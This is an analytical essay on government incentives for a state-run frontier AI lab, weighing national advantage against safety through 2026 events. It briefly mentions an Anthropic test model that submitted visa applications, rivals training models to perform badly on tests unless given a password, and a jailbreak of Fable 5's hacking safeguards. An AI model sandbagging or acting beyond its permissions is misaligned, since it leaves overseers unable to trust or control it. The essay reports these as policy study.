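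## What would a government want from a frontier AI lab?

General Groves wanted plutonium quickly and NASA's leaders wanted frequent launches, and both accepted dangers to get them. Officials in charge of a frontier AI lab would want several things at once. One way to write down their objective is as a weighted sum:

U = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w₇G₇ + sS − kC

G₁ to G₇ are the amounts of seven political goods a lab can supply: military and intelligence capability, prestige from being first, data centres and jobs in politically useful places, contracts for political allies, influence over model outputs, well-timed releases, and revenue. Each w is the value officials place on one unit of the corresponding good. S is the expected harm that the lab's precautions prevent, and C is what the lab costs the treasury.

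The formula extends Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which the politician weighs jobs against the trouble of getting a subsidy approved. As in that model, k is probably below 1 because officials spend the public's money. The weight on safety, s, is the share of the harm from an accident that the official feels. An official who expected to answer for all the damage would have an s of 1, and one who expected to have left office by then would have an s close to 0.

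Suppose a lab can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. A hacking model for the intelligence agencies would add 10 units of military capability and prevent 2 units of harm by finding flaws in American software. A tool that detects when models deceive their operators would add 2 units of capability and prevent 8 units of harm. Let w be the value an official places on a unit of military capability, and s the share of the harm he feels. He chooses the hacking model when 10w + 2s > 2w + 8s, or w > 0.75s. The threshold for w is therefore 0.75 if he feels all of the harm, but only 0.075 if he feels a tenth of it.

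People who disagree about a government AI lab mostly disagree about how much weight each goal should or would get. Aschenbrenner expects military capability to dominate, while Schneier and Sanders would give no weight to being first. The formula is a simplification, since a president, a general and a senator would each weigh the goals differently, and some officials might refuse to exceed a certain level of risk whatever the benefit.

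### Military power and intelligence

A lab could supply the armed forces with models that plan operations or pick out targets in satellite images, and the intelligence agencies with models that break into foreign computers. Governments are already buying such models, which is strong evidence that they want them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the result as "the premier AI-enabled fighting force".

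Demand for military AI predates President Trump. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned that the Pentagon had to adopt AI quickly or risk losing the next big war, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. The commission also wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on basic AI research by 2026. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, chaired the commission, and its members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. They knew the technology well, but their industry stood to receive much of the money.

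In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to remove barriers to rapid use of AI and to make sure their systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons so that AI systems would "respect the chain of command". Generals and safety researchers both want models that obey, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless as well as dangerous, but an obedient model gives no protection against an official who orders something terrible.

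Officials also want to see new models before anyone else does. The draft of the June 2026 order on early access gave them up to 90 days with a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed version allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, evaluates the models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the intelligence agencies had asked for a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

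A government could use early access to a model for safety or espionage. An agency that tests whether a model can break into a domestic power station also learns whether it could break into a foreign one.

### Being first

A lab gives a government prestige by training the world's best model and publicizing it. American officials from both parties have said they want to lead in AI. President Biden's January 2025 order on data centres, in the Federal Register (2025), warned that competitors were already "racing to take the lead". Within days of taking office that month, President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in an order reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

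The most direct call for a state programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence purchasing rules. It attached no safety conditions and offered little evidence that China's government was racing to AGI.

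The commission's plan would have paid private companies to do the work, so it would have created a government AI lab only if the contracts had let officials decide on training and release. Congress didn't adopt the plan. The commission still follows AI closely. Its 2026 report makes 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) names AI, chips and data security as the main subjects.

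The closest thing to a state AI programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and put the Department of Energy in charge. TRT World reports that the department had 90 days to list the government's computing resources and 270 days to show a first working version of a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents. The platform is for scientific research, and the department relies on partners such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the most capable general-purpose models. The Genesis Mission is therefore not a frontier lab, although it could become the basis for one.

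*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the historian Tooze finds the White House's comparison of AI to the Manhattan Project unhelpful because the central figures in AI are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials built the bomb. He also notes that the Manhattan Project was a model of the government-funded science that the Trump administration opposes.

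On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This is the clearest case of seeking prestige for its own sake, because the new name does nothing for the army or for safety. But the change required giving up almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how much a president would sacrifice to be first.

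### What the models say

An AI lab can offer a politician influence over the answers that millions of people get to their questions, which no steelworks could. Its staff can change those answers through the examples they train a model on, the human ratings they use to reward it, or the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. A single edit can be enough to change them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its hidden instructions.

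Since 2023, China has legally required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators test models before companies may offer them to the public. This is very strong evidence that China's government wants chatbots to conform to its political values.

The American evidence is harder to interpret. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One of his complaints was that a leading model had changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. That was a real fault, it is reasonable to want neutral models, and the order covers only what the government buys. But it names diversity programmes as an example of dogma, and officials of one party decide whether a model is neutral. In a government AI lab, officials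 would have the same power over the model itself, before anyone outside the lab had seen it.

### Data centres and jobs

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians mainly want surplus jobs from a firm, but an AI lab can't supply many of them. Britain's National Coal Board employed about 700,000 people when it took over the mines in 1947, while a leading AI company employs thousands. Most of those are specialists, and a minister who replaced them with his supporters would ruin the lab. A data centre may employ more than a thousand people during construction but only a hundred or so permanently.

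The choice of site could still matter a lot to a politician. NASA put its centre for human spaceflight in Houston in 1961, when a Houston congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the subcommittee that controlled its budget. NASA had respectable reasons, including land from a local university, but few people thought the location was a coincidence. Members of Congress would probably also fight over where to put a national AI lab.

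Politicians might also fight to keep a government lab's data centres out of their districts. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes widespread opposition to data centres before the November 2026 elections, mostly because voters connect them with higher electricity bills. A politician in a district with such opposition would put a negative weight on a new data centre. A government could avoid some of this opposition by building on its own land. In 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

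### Contracts and revenue

A lab spends far more on chips, buildings and electricity than on staff, so the favours it can do are mostly contracts. Only a few companies make good chips, so officials have more choice over who builds the data centres and supplies the power. There is little direct evidence that politicians steer this AI money to their friends, but the companies behave as if friendship mattered. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists ways technology companies have courted Trump, including donations to his White House ballroom, and attributes this to their need for government contracts. Officials can also use contracts to punish a company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

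The lab would earn revenue by selling access to its models. A treasury that had spent tens of billions on the lab would want to recover some of that money, and officials could promise voters a dividend. They would then have much the same reason as a private owner to release models early.

The best evidence on revenue comes from chip exports. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to protect its lead. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some of these chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow a better Nvidia chip for 25 percent. The government seems to have traded some of its national advantage for money. Officials also argued that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips if they could buy them, but that is a reason to allow the sales, not a reason for the government to take a share.

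### Releases before elections

Officials who decide when to release a model could launch a popular one a month before an election, or hold back one that might put people out of work until after it. Electoral motives could therefore rush or delay a release regardless of whether the model was ready.

The evidence that governments would do this with AI is weak and consists mainly of analogies, such as the state banks that lent more in election years. The Soviet space programme is perhaps a closer analogy. After the success of Sputnik in October 1957, Khrushchev wanted another spectacular launch for the fortieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution the following month. Engineers had less than four weeks to prepare Sputnik 2, which carried the dog Laika, who died within hours when the cabin overheated.

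In the five weeks before the elections of 3 November 2026, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies and announced a task force on AI. The timing fits a political motive, but public alarm about AI was also growing, and any government might have wanted to respond to it. We can't tell from a single election whether the election affected the timing.

### Defence is a real benefit

Military capability can benefit everyone, while an unneeded job only moves votes from one politician to another. If a lab finds the flaws in the software that runs the power grid before a foreign army does, supporters of every party keep their electricity. Private companies will supply too little of this protection because they can't charge everyone who benefits. The social view says state firms should correct this sort of market failure.

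If v is the value to the public of a unit of military capability, the harm comes from the gap between w and v. A lab that ignored defence would also be making a mistake, but officials often want more military capability than is useful to the public. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, many more than it would have taken to destroy the Soviet Union. Tooze cites a Brookings study that put the cost of the nuclear arms race to the United States between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1990s money. Some of that spending bought protection. But military strength is relative, so if a rival responds to each improvement with one of its own, v may be small even when w is large.

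The case against political control is therefore weaker for an AI lab than for a coal mine. For the lab, that case depends on how much officials overvalue military power, which is harder to establish than whether a mine employs too many miners.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

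Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he added that falling behind would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that whoever was ahead could deal with them better. On this reasoning a larger lead raises S, so a government that cared only about safety would also want to be first. This claim is empirical, so someone could accept it whatever weights they held, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to be first for other reasons.

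The Super Intelligence Force won't build models. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it is not an AI research laboratory. Officials describing its charter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The charter also covers whether the law should require labs to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

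The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: attacks on computers and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The Force's leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

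Trump's announcement was mostly about leading the world, but nearly everything on the Force's early agenda concerns risk, which is some evidence that its members take safety seriously. However, the agenda is about information, and nothing on it would let officials stop a dangerous training run. The members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether the Force would produce anything lasting.

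The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, standards for advanced models, and the damage that too much regulation could do. The deadline is 12 February 2027, counting from the first meeting, though the charter allows an extension. The report had not appeared by late November 2026.

### China's aims

The Chinese government's published goals include leading in AI and using it widely. Its 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy, from August 2025, is mainly about using AI in industry, science and public services. It set targets for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese leaders also say that AI must stay safe and controllable, and they have proposed an international organisation for cooperation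 on it. None of these documents commits the state to a race for AGI, although the founders of some Chinese companies talk about building it.

American officials describe China's aims differently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent on them. It compared these models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies later had to remove at great expense. There is also a commercial explanation, since a company short of chips can't serve many customers itself and free models are a good way to become known. The committee had a reason to stress the threat, because its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

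The Chinese army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to the US-China Commission's 2026 report, as relayed by CNBC and then by UA.News in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The American army wants the same thing. The two governments seem to care about military capability and national standing to a similar degree. They differ more over what models may output, where the Chinese government's demands are much broader and have the force of law.

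### Public models outside the race

Some publicly funded models have different aims. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They wanted a model that researchers could inspect and that Swiss organisations could use without depending on a foreign company. They published the weights, the code and a full account of the training data, and they left out content from websites that didn't want AI companies to use it. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Spain's ALIA models cover Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as Spanish, and Singapore's SEA-LION models are for the languages of Southeast Asia.

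These models show that governments can fund AI without joining a race, but they are weak evidence of what the American or Chinese government would want. A country that can't afford to compete at the frontier gives up little by saying that it has other goals. Apertus also didn't come from a government AI lab, because university researchers, not ministers, made the decisions about it. And politicians can find prestige even in a small model. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced his country's language model himself at a big technology fair in Barcelona.

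### How much official statements reveal

Officials choose their words for their audience. A commission set up to study the threat from China will emphasize that threat, and a president will tell voters that their country is going to win. Officials can also hide their real aim, as Groves hid his from most of the Manhattan Project's scientists.

On the political view, though, even insincere statements are useful evidence. Politicians say what they expect to win support, so their speeches show which goods they think their supporters value. American officials of both parties talk about leadership year after year, probably because they believe the message wins support. The message may be changing. NDTV reports that fear of job losses and of losing control of AI had largely overshadowed the promised benefits before the 2026 elections. If voters are frightened enough, safety becomes a political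 good too, at least where voters can see it.

The weight a government gives each objective also changes when a new administration takes over. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with long passages on workers' rights, equity and safety. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. A national lab would outlast several presidents, so whoever sets one up can't choose the aims of the people who will later run it.

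Decisions that cost money are better evidence of what a government wants than speeches are. Restrictions on chip exports cost American companies sales, so they show that officials will sacrifice some revenue for national advantage. The Commerce Department tightened them again in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The revenue-sharing deals with Nvidia and AMD show that there are limits to how much officials will sacrifice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for doing too little about chips diverted to China, so members of the same administration evidently weighed national advantage differently.

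The evidence on safety is more mixed. Officials delayed Anthropic's Fable 5, which lost the company some business and slightly reduced the country's lead. In the same month, they accepted a third of the time with new models that they had first requested, and made the arrangement voluntary. These decisions suggest that the administration gives safety some weight, especially after it has heard of a specific problem, but generally doesn't want to slow the industry much.

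### What the lab's own people would want

The officials wouldn't get everything they asked for, because the lab's managers and scientists would have aims too. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government offices seek bigger budgets, which bring them staff and influence. The director of an AI lab would have a strong argument for a bigger budget, since more computing power usually produces a better model. The director could also warn that a rival was about to catch up. According to Tooze, private contractors did this throughout the Cold War, working to keep Washington's foreign policy establishment on permanent alert so that the money would keep coming.

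Scientists also like to see whether something works, as Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos told him. Many researchers at today's AI companies joined to build AGI, and a government lab would have to hire largely from those companies. Some joined because they were worried about safety, and they might push harder for it than any official would.

Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos physicist who promoted code locks for nuclear bombs, shows how both motives can exist in one person. By 1978 he directed the laboratory, and President Carter was considering a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Agnew and Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, met Carter and argued that the weapons would become unreliable without tests. Agnew later claimed that they had changed the president's mind. They may have been sincere, since computers in 1978 were a poor substitute for a test, but a ban would also have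 ended much of their laboratories' work. The United States has tested no nuclear weapons since 1992, and the laboratories still certify that the stockpile works.

Carter had trained for Rickover's reactor programme as a young naval officer, so he knew more about nuclear technology than any other president. He still had to rely on what the two directors told him. Officials would depend on an AI lab's staff at least as much. Staff who disliked their orders could also leave for a private company, as long as the government still let private companies do the same work.

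## Would safety rank above national advantage?

Officials running a frontier lab would fund some safety work even if they cared only about beating China, because secure model weights and reliable, obedient systems also help a country win. A government can therefore spend heavily on safety and still rank it last among its priorities.

Delay, disclosure and limits on the state's own use are a better test, because each requires the government to give something up. A lab that holds a model back for three months to investigate a strange test result gives its rivals three months to catch up. If it publishes the result, other labs can avoid the same mistake, but rivals also learn something about the model, and the minister has to answer awkward questions. A government that bars its own agencies from using a model for mass surveillance gives up a capability that other governments may keep.

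How much national advantage a government gives up by delaying for safety also depends on how close its rivals are. When the nearest rival is two years behind, a three-month delay would lose little of that advantage, so accepting one is only weak evidence that the government ranks safety higher.

### When caution is worth the price

Suppose an office-holder can develop a model quickly or carefully. Winning the race is worth S to him. A catastrophe would do harm D, and he feels a share f of it. (In the earlier formula for a government's aims, S was the harm prevented and s the felt share. Here S is the value of winning.) The fast path gives him a probability p₁ of winning and q₁ of a catastrophe. The careful path gives him p₂ and q₂, which are both lower. He prefers the careful path when

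p₂S − q₂fD > p₁S − q₁fD

which rearranges to

fD/S > (p₁ − p₂) / (q₁ − q₂)

The right-hand side is the chance of winning that he gives up, divided by the chance of catastrophe that he removes.

Suppose the fast path gives a 70 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and the careful path gives 50 percent and 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The careful path lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 4, so an office-holder would choose it only if fD exceeded 5S. If he felt all the harm, he would choose it if a catastrophe was more than five times as bad as winning was good. If he felt a tenth of the harm, the catastrophe would have to be more than fifty times as bad.

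| Situation (illustrative numbers) | Chance of winning given up | Chance of catastrophe removed | Felt share f | Caution wins if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 points | 4 points | 1 | 5S |
| Larger lead | 5 points | 4 points | 1 | 1.25S |
| Short term of office | 20 points | 4 points | 0.2 | 25S |
| Disbelief in the risk | 20 points | 0.8 points | 1 | 25S |
| Short term and disbelief | 20 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 | 125S |
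| Careless rival | 20 points | 2 points | 1 | 10S |

With the larger lead, caution lowers the chance of winning only from 90 to 85 percent. The office-holder with a short term expects to leave in two years. If the catastrophe happens, it is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, so there is a one-in-five chance that he will still be in office to answer for it. He may benefit much sooner, since a president can announce a record-breaking model the day it is ready.

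The disbeliever thinks the engineers exaggerate the risks fivefold, so he estimates 1 percent and 0.2 percent where they estimate 5 percent and 1 percent. If he saw no risk, he would never choose caution, however much an accident would hurt him. The space shuttle's managers were close to seeing no risk.

The last row includes the risk from a rival's victory. Suppose the rival wins whenever the office-holder loses, and the rival's victory brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Caution makes that victory 20 percentage points more likely, which adds back 2 of the 4 points of risk it removed. If the rival's victory brought a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, caution would not reduce the total risk. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force makes this argument for staying ahead. It is reasonable, but in this example it cancels the case for caution only if the rival is four times as dangerous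 as the office-holder's own fast path. An office-holder may also suffer less politically from a catastrophe that a foreign government causes, because voters will blame someone else.

A short term of office matters less for the worst outcomes. An AI that kills everyone would also kill officials who had left office, so an official who believes in that danger has a strong reason to avoid it. A short term does more to weaken the incentive to prevent smaller, slower harms, such as a stolen model that helps someone make a biological weapon six years later.

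### The case that a state lab would be safer

*Should we nationalize AI development?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the simplest version of this case. Under its proposal, the US government would ban private companies from building very large models and hire their researchers into a single agency, which would run its own research. The post argues that companies neglect safety because each fears that another will build AGI first. A merged lab would be more capable than any of them and have fewer competitors to fear, so it could spend more of its time on safety.

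In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western labs, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could also slow down separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety too, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

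A single project could also pool the West's computing power. This would speed up its work, and a project that is further ahead can pause for longer later without losing its lead. Forethought thinks a pause would be most valuable between the point where AI matches people and the point where it far surpasses them. In the example above, pooling would move the office-holder from the first row of the table towards the second.

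The number of labs affects the total risk even if none of them is reckless. If five labs each run an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10 percent. A single lab running a 5 percent risk would be safer than the five combined. The benefit of having one lab shrinks if the five would use similar methods and make the same mistakes, or if the single lab trains as many dangerous models as the five would have.

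Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks a private project, a national project and a US-led project with allies on seven qualities. He ranks the national project second for safety and the private project last, because he argues that companies have investors to satisfy and limited cash, and don't have to count the harm they do to outsiders. He also ranks the national project first for security, since a state can vet staff and guard buildings more strictly than a company can. The rankings are his own judgement, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

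But shareholders also have something to lose from an accident. Victims can sue a company until it runs out of money, and shareholders in a company worth close to $2 trillion could lose a lot. Governments are much harder to sue. People who blamed their cancers on fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests won damages in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the award three years later because federal law protects officials' policy judgements from such claims. So nationalizing a lab would remove its investors' impatience and their fear of lawsuits.

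### The case that it would race harder

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, replied to the question on the forum with three objections. He said a government could put far more money into AI than a company could, since by his figures the US government spent $6 trillion a year and Google's parent company spent $0.2 trillion. He also said a race between nations could be more hostile than a race between companies, and might turn violent. His third objection was that the government cared less about extinction from AI than the leading labs did, and knew less about it. He thought most people who worried about extinction wouldn't want to nationalize AI at that time.

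He expected the objection about money to matter less as companies' budgets grew, and he was probably right. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic alone hopes to raise up to $75 billion by selling shares, so it is hard to argue that private labs are safe because they have little money.

The other two objections have held up better. The questioner couldn't see why a country would attack the United States over AI, and suggested that the US government present the lab as a project for all humanity and invite talented people from every country. Carey answered that the government's most prominent message about AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China. He thought rivals might covertly sabotage each other's projects, as the United States and Israel had done to Iran's nuclear programme.

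The questioner also thought officials were ignorant of the risk rather than indifferent to it, and that a state lab could fix this by hiring the companies' worried researchers. This is the agency view of the problem. The political view suggests that well-informed officials might still choose to race. Carey granted that a government has better reasons than a company to protect its population, and said his answer could change as more people who understood the danger joined the government.

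China's response may be the most important unknown in the argument. Forethought expects that a single Western project would prompt China to centralise its own work, speed up and try harder to steal the model. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China sped up as much as the West, both sides would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and neither would have gained time for a pause.

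Allies could react badly too. Belfield points out that an American project would depend on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. If the United States shut its allies out, they could in principle withhold both and build their own lab. He doubts they would, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence, but the possibility is one reason he prefers a joint project. He also thinks a joint project would alarm China less, because a president could hardly plan a surprise attack through an organisation with so many foreign staff.

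A bigger lead helps safety only if officials know they have it and are willing to give some of it up. Barnett and Scher describe how hard a lead is to measure. A rival can hide its best model, or train it to do badly on tests unless the user supplies a password. A successful theft can also wipe out the lead overnight. An official who isn't sure how far ahead he is will probably assume the lead is small or gone.

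He may also find it hard to slow down even when he is sure. Forethought argues that if the government sets up a project to beat China, pausing becomes politically harder, however large the lead. The Manhattan Project had nobody left to race by the end of 1944 but carried on at full speed. Hanford did cut its emissions after the war, so a government can use a lead to be more careful, but Hanford's managers could cut emissions without making less plutonium.

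Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. When several companies work at the frontier, each has experts who can recognise a rival's bad practice and a good commercial reason to point it out. In a single project, nearly everyone who could spot an error works for the organisation that made it. Belfield notes that a national project could even hide that it had started a training run. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid its budget from Congress and most of the Cabinet, and a similarly classified AI project could hide a failed safety test.

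Forethought's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate too much power in a few hands, though its researchers acknowledge their uncertainty. They don't expect the project to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, but someone who put it at 50 percent might accept more concentrated power for even a small gain in safety. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), their later work, looks instead at a collaboration between governments. They published it as unfinished research that they didn't plan to continue.

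The argument that a state lab would be safer is strongest if the domestic race is the main source of danger and China responds slowly, and weakest if the people in charge don't believe the warnings. Nobody can observe China's response to a project that doesn't exist, but officials in Washington spent much of 2026 deciding what to do about frontier models, and their decisions are some evidence about the people in charge.

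### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Foreign nationals could not use either model without a licence, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

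Officials worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written explanation. The public went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors and technology executives warned that the freeze gave Chinese competitors a chance to catch up.

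Officials accepted the delay over the company's objections, which is evidence that a government would be careful. A government that cared only about being first would not have interfered with Fable 5.

The details are less reassuring. The order applied only to foreigners, though an American criminal with a working jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one. Officials may have used export controls because no other law let them act so quickly, in which case the focus on foreigners reflects the law more than their priorities. Still, Lutnick's 30 June letter lifting the controls discussed "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that goods end up with the wrong buyer. He also said publicly that the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

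On 26 June officials cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of government departments and private companies, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, and the government was among its users. There was a good reason for this, because vetted organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and fix holes in their own software. But a government that cared only about national advantage would have restored the models in the same order.

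Officials may also have been harder on Anthropic because they were already in a dispute with it. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and the two sides were in court over the designation.

Officials slowed OpenAI down even though it wasn't in a fight with the government. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and giving the model only to a small group of partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea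 of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

He had a point, because permission to use the best model before one's competitors is worth a lot of money, and an official who can grant it has a new favour to hand out. There's no evidence that anyone used the GPT-5.6 list this way. It would be hard to find any because, according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*, neither OpenAI nor the government explained what the security concerns were or how officials chose among customers. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether officials had found a serious danger, were being generally cautious, or wanted time with the model before foreign governments saw it.

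In both cases officials were willing to delay a release, but they told the public very little. The delays also required little sacrifice, since they lasted only weeks, American companies were ahead, and the developers could keep training their next models in the meantime. Even an official who gave safety little weight might have agreed to them.

### The calls to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow AI progress. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman and Elon Musk said the same day that they shared his concerns. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety.

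Companies in a race rarely ask for a slower one, but a government could slow them all at once, which they couldn't easily do themselves. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, who go on taking the same risks. If they all slowed together, none would lose ground to the others, and the only drawback would be a smaller lead over China. Supporters of a single project expect the same benefit from a state lab.

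President Trump rejected the idea within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He conceded that some rules would be necessary, according to dpa-AFX's *Trump Says AI Going To Be More Good Than Bad* (2026), and Vice President Vance acknowledged that AI carried risks. But Trump argued that more guardrails could make the country lose its lead, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

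David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also doubted their motives, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous liability claims.

Sacks was right that nobody was forcing the companies to hurry. But being free to slow down alone doesn't stop a competitor from carrying on. His remark about liability also supports leaving AI in private hands. If fear of lawsuits makes executives cautious, the law has made them feel more of the harm their companies could cause, as intended. Officials running a state lab would have much less reason to fear lawsuits.

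The September decision is the best evidence so far that this administration would rank national advantage above safety when the two seriously conflict. It isn't conclusive, because Trump also said that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Under the decision rule, a president who sees little danger will refuse to slow down even if he cares a great deal about public safety, so no one can tell from his actions alone whether he puts national advantage first or just sees little danger. The difference matters because a frightening accident could change a president's mind about the danger within a week, while changing his priorities would take much more.

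An official overseeing a state lab who doesn't believe in a risk is about as dangerous to the public as one who doesn't care about it. Engineers who thought a president was wrong about a danger would normally try to persuade the public, but in a classified lab they could go to prison for doing so. Trump ended his Monday post with a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers".

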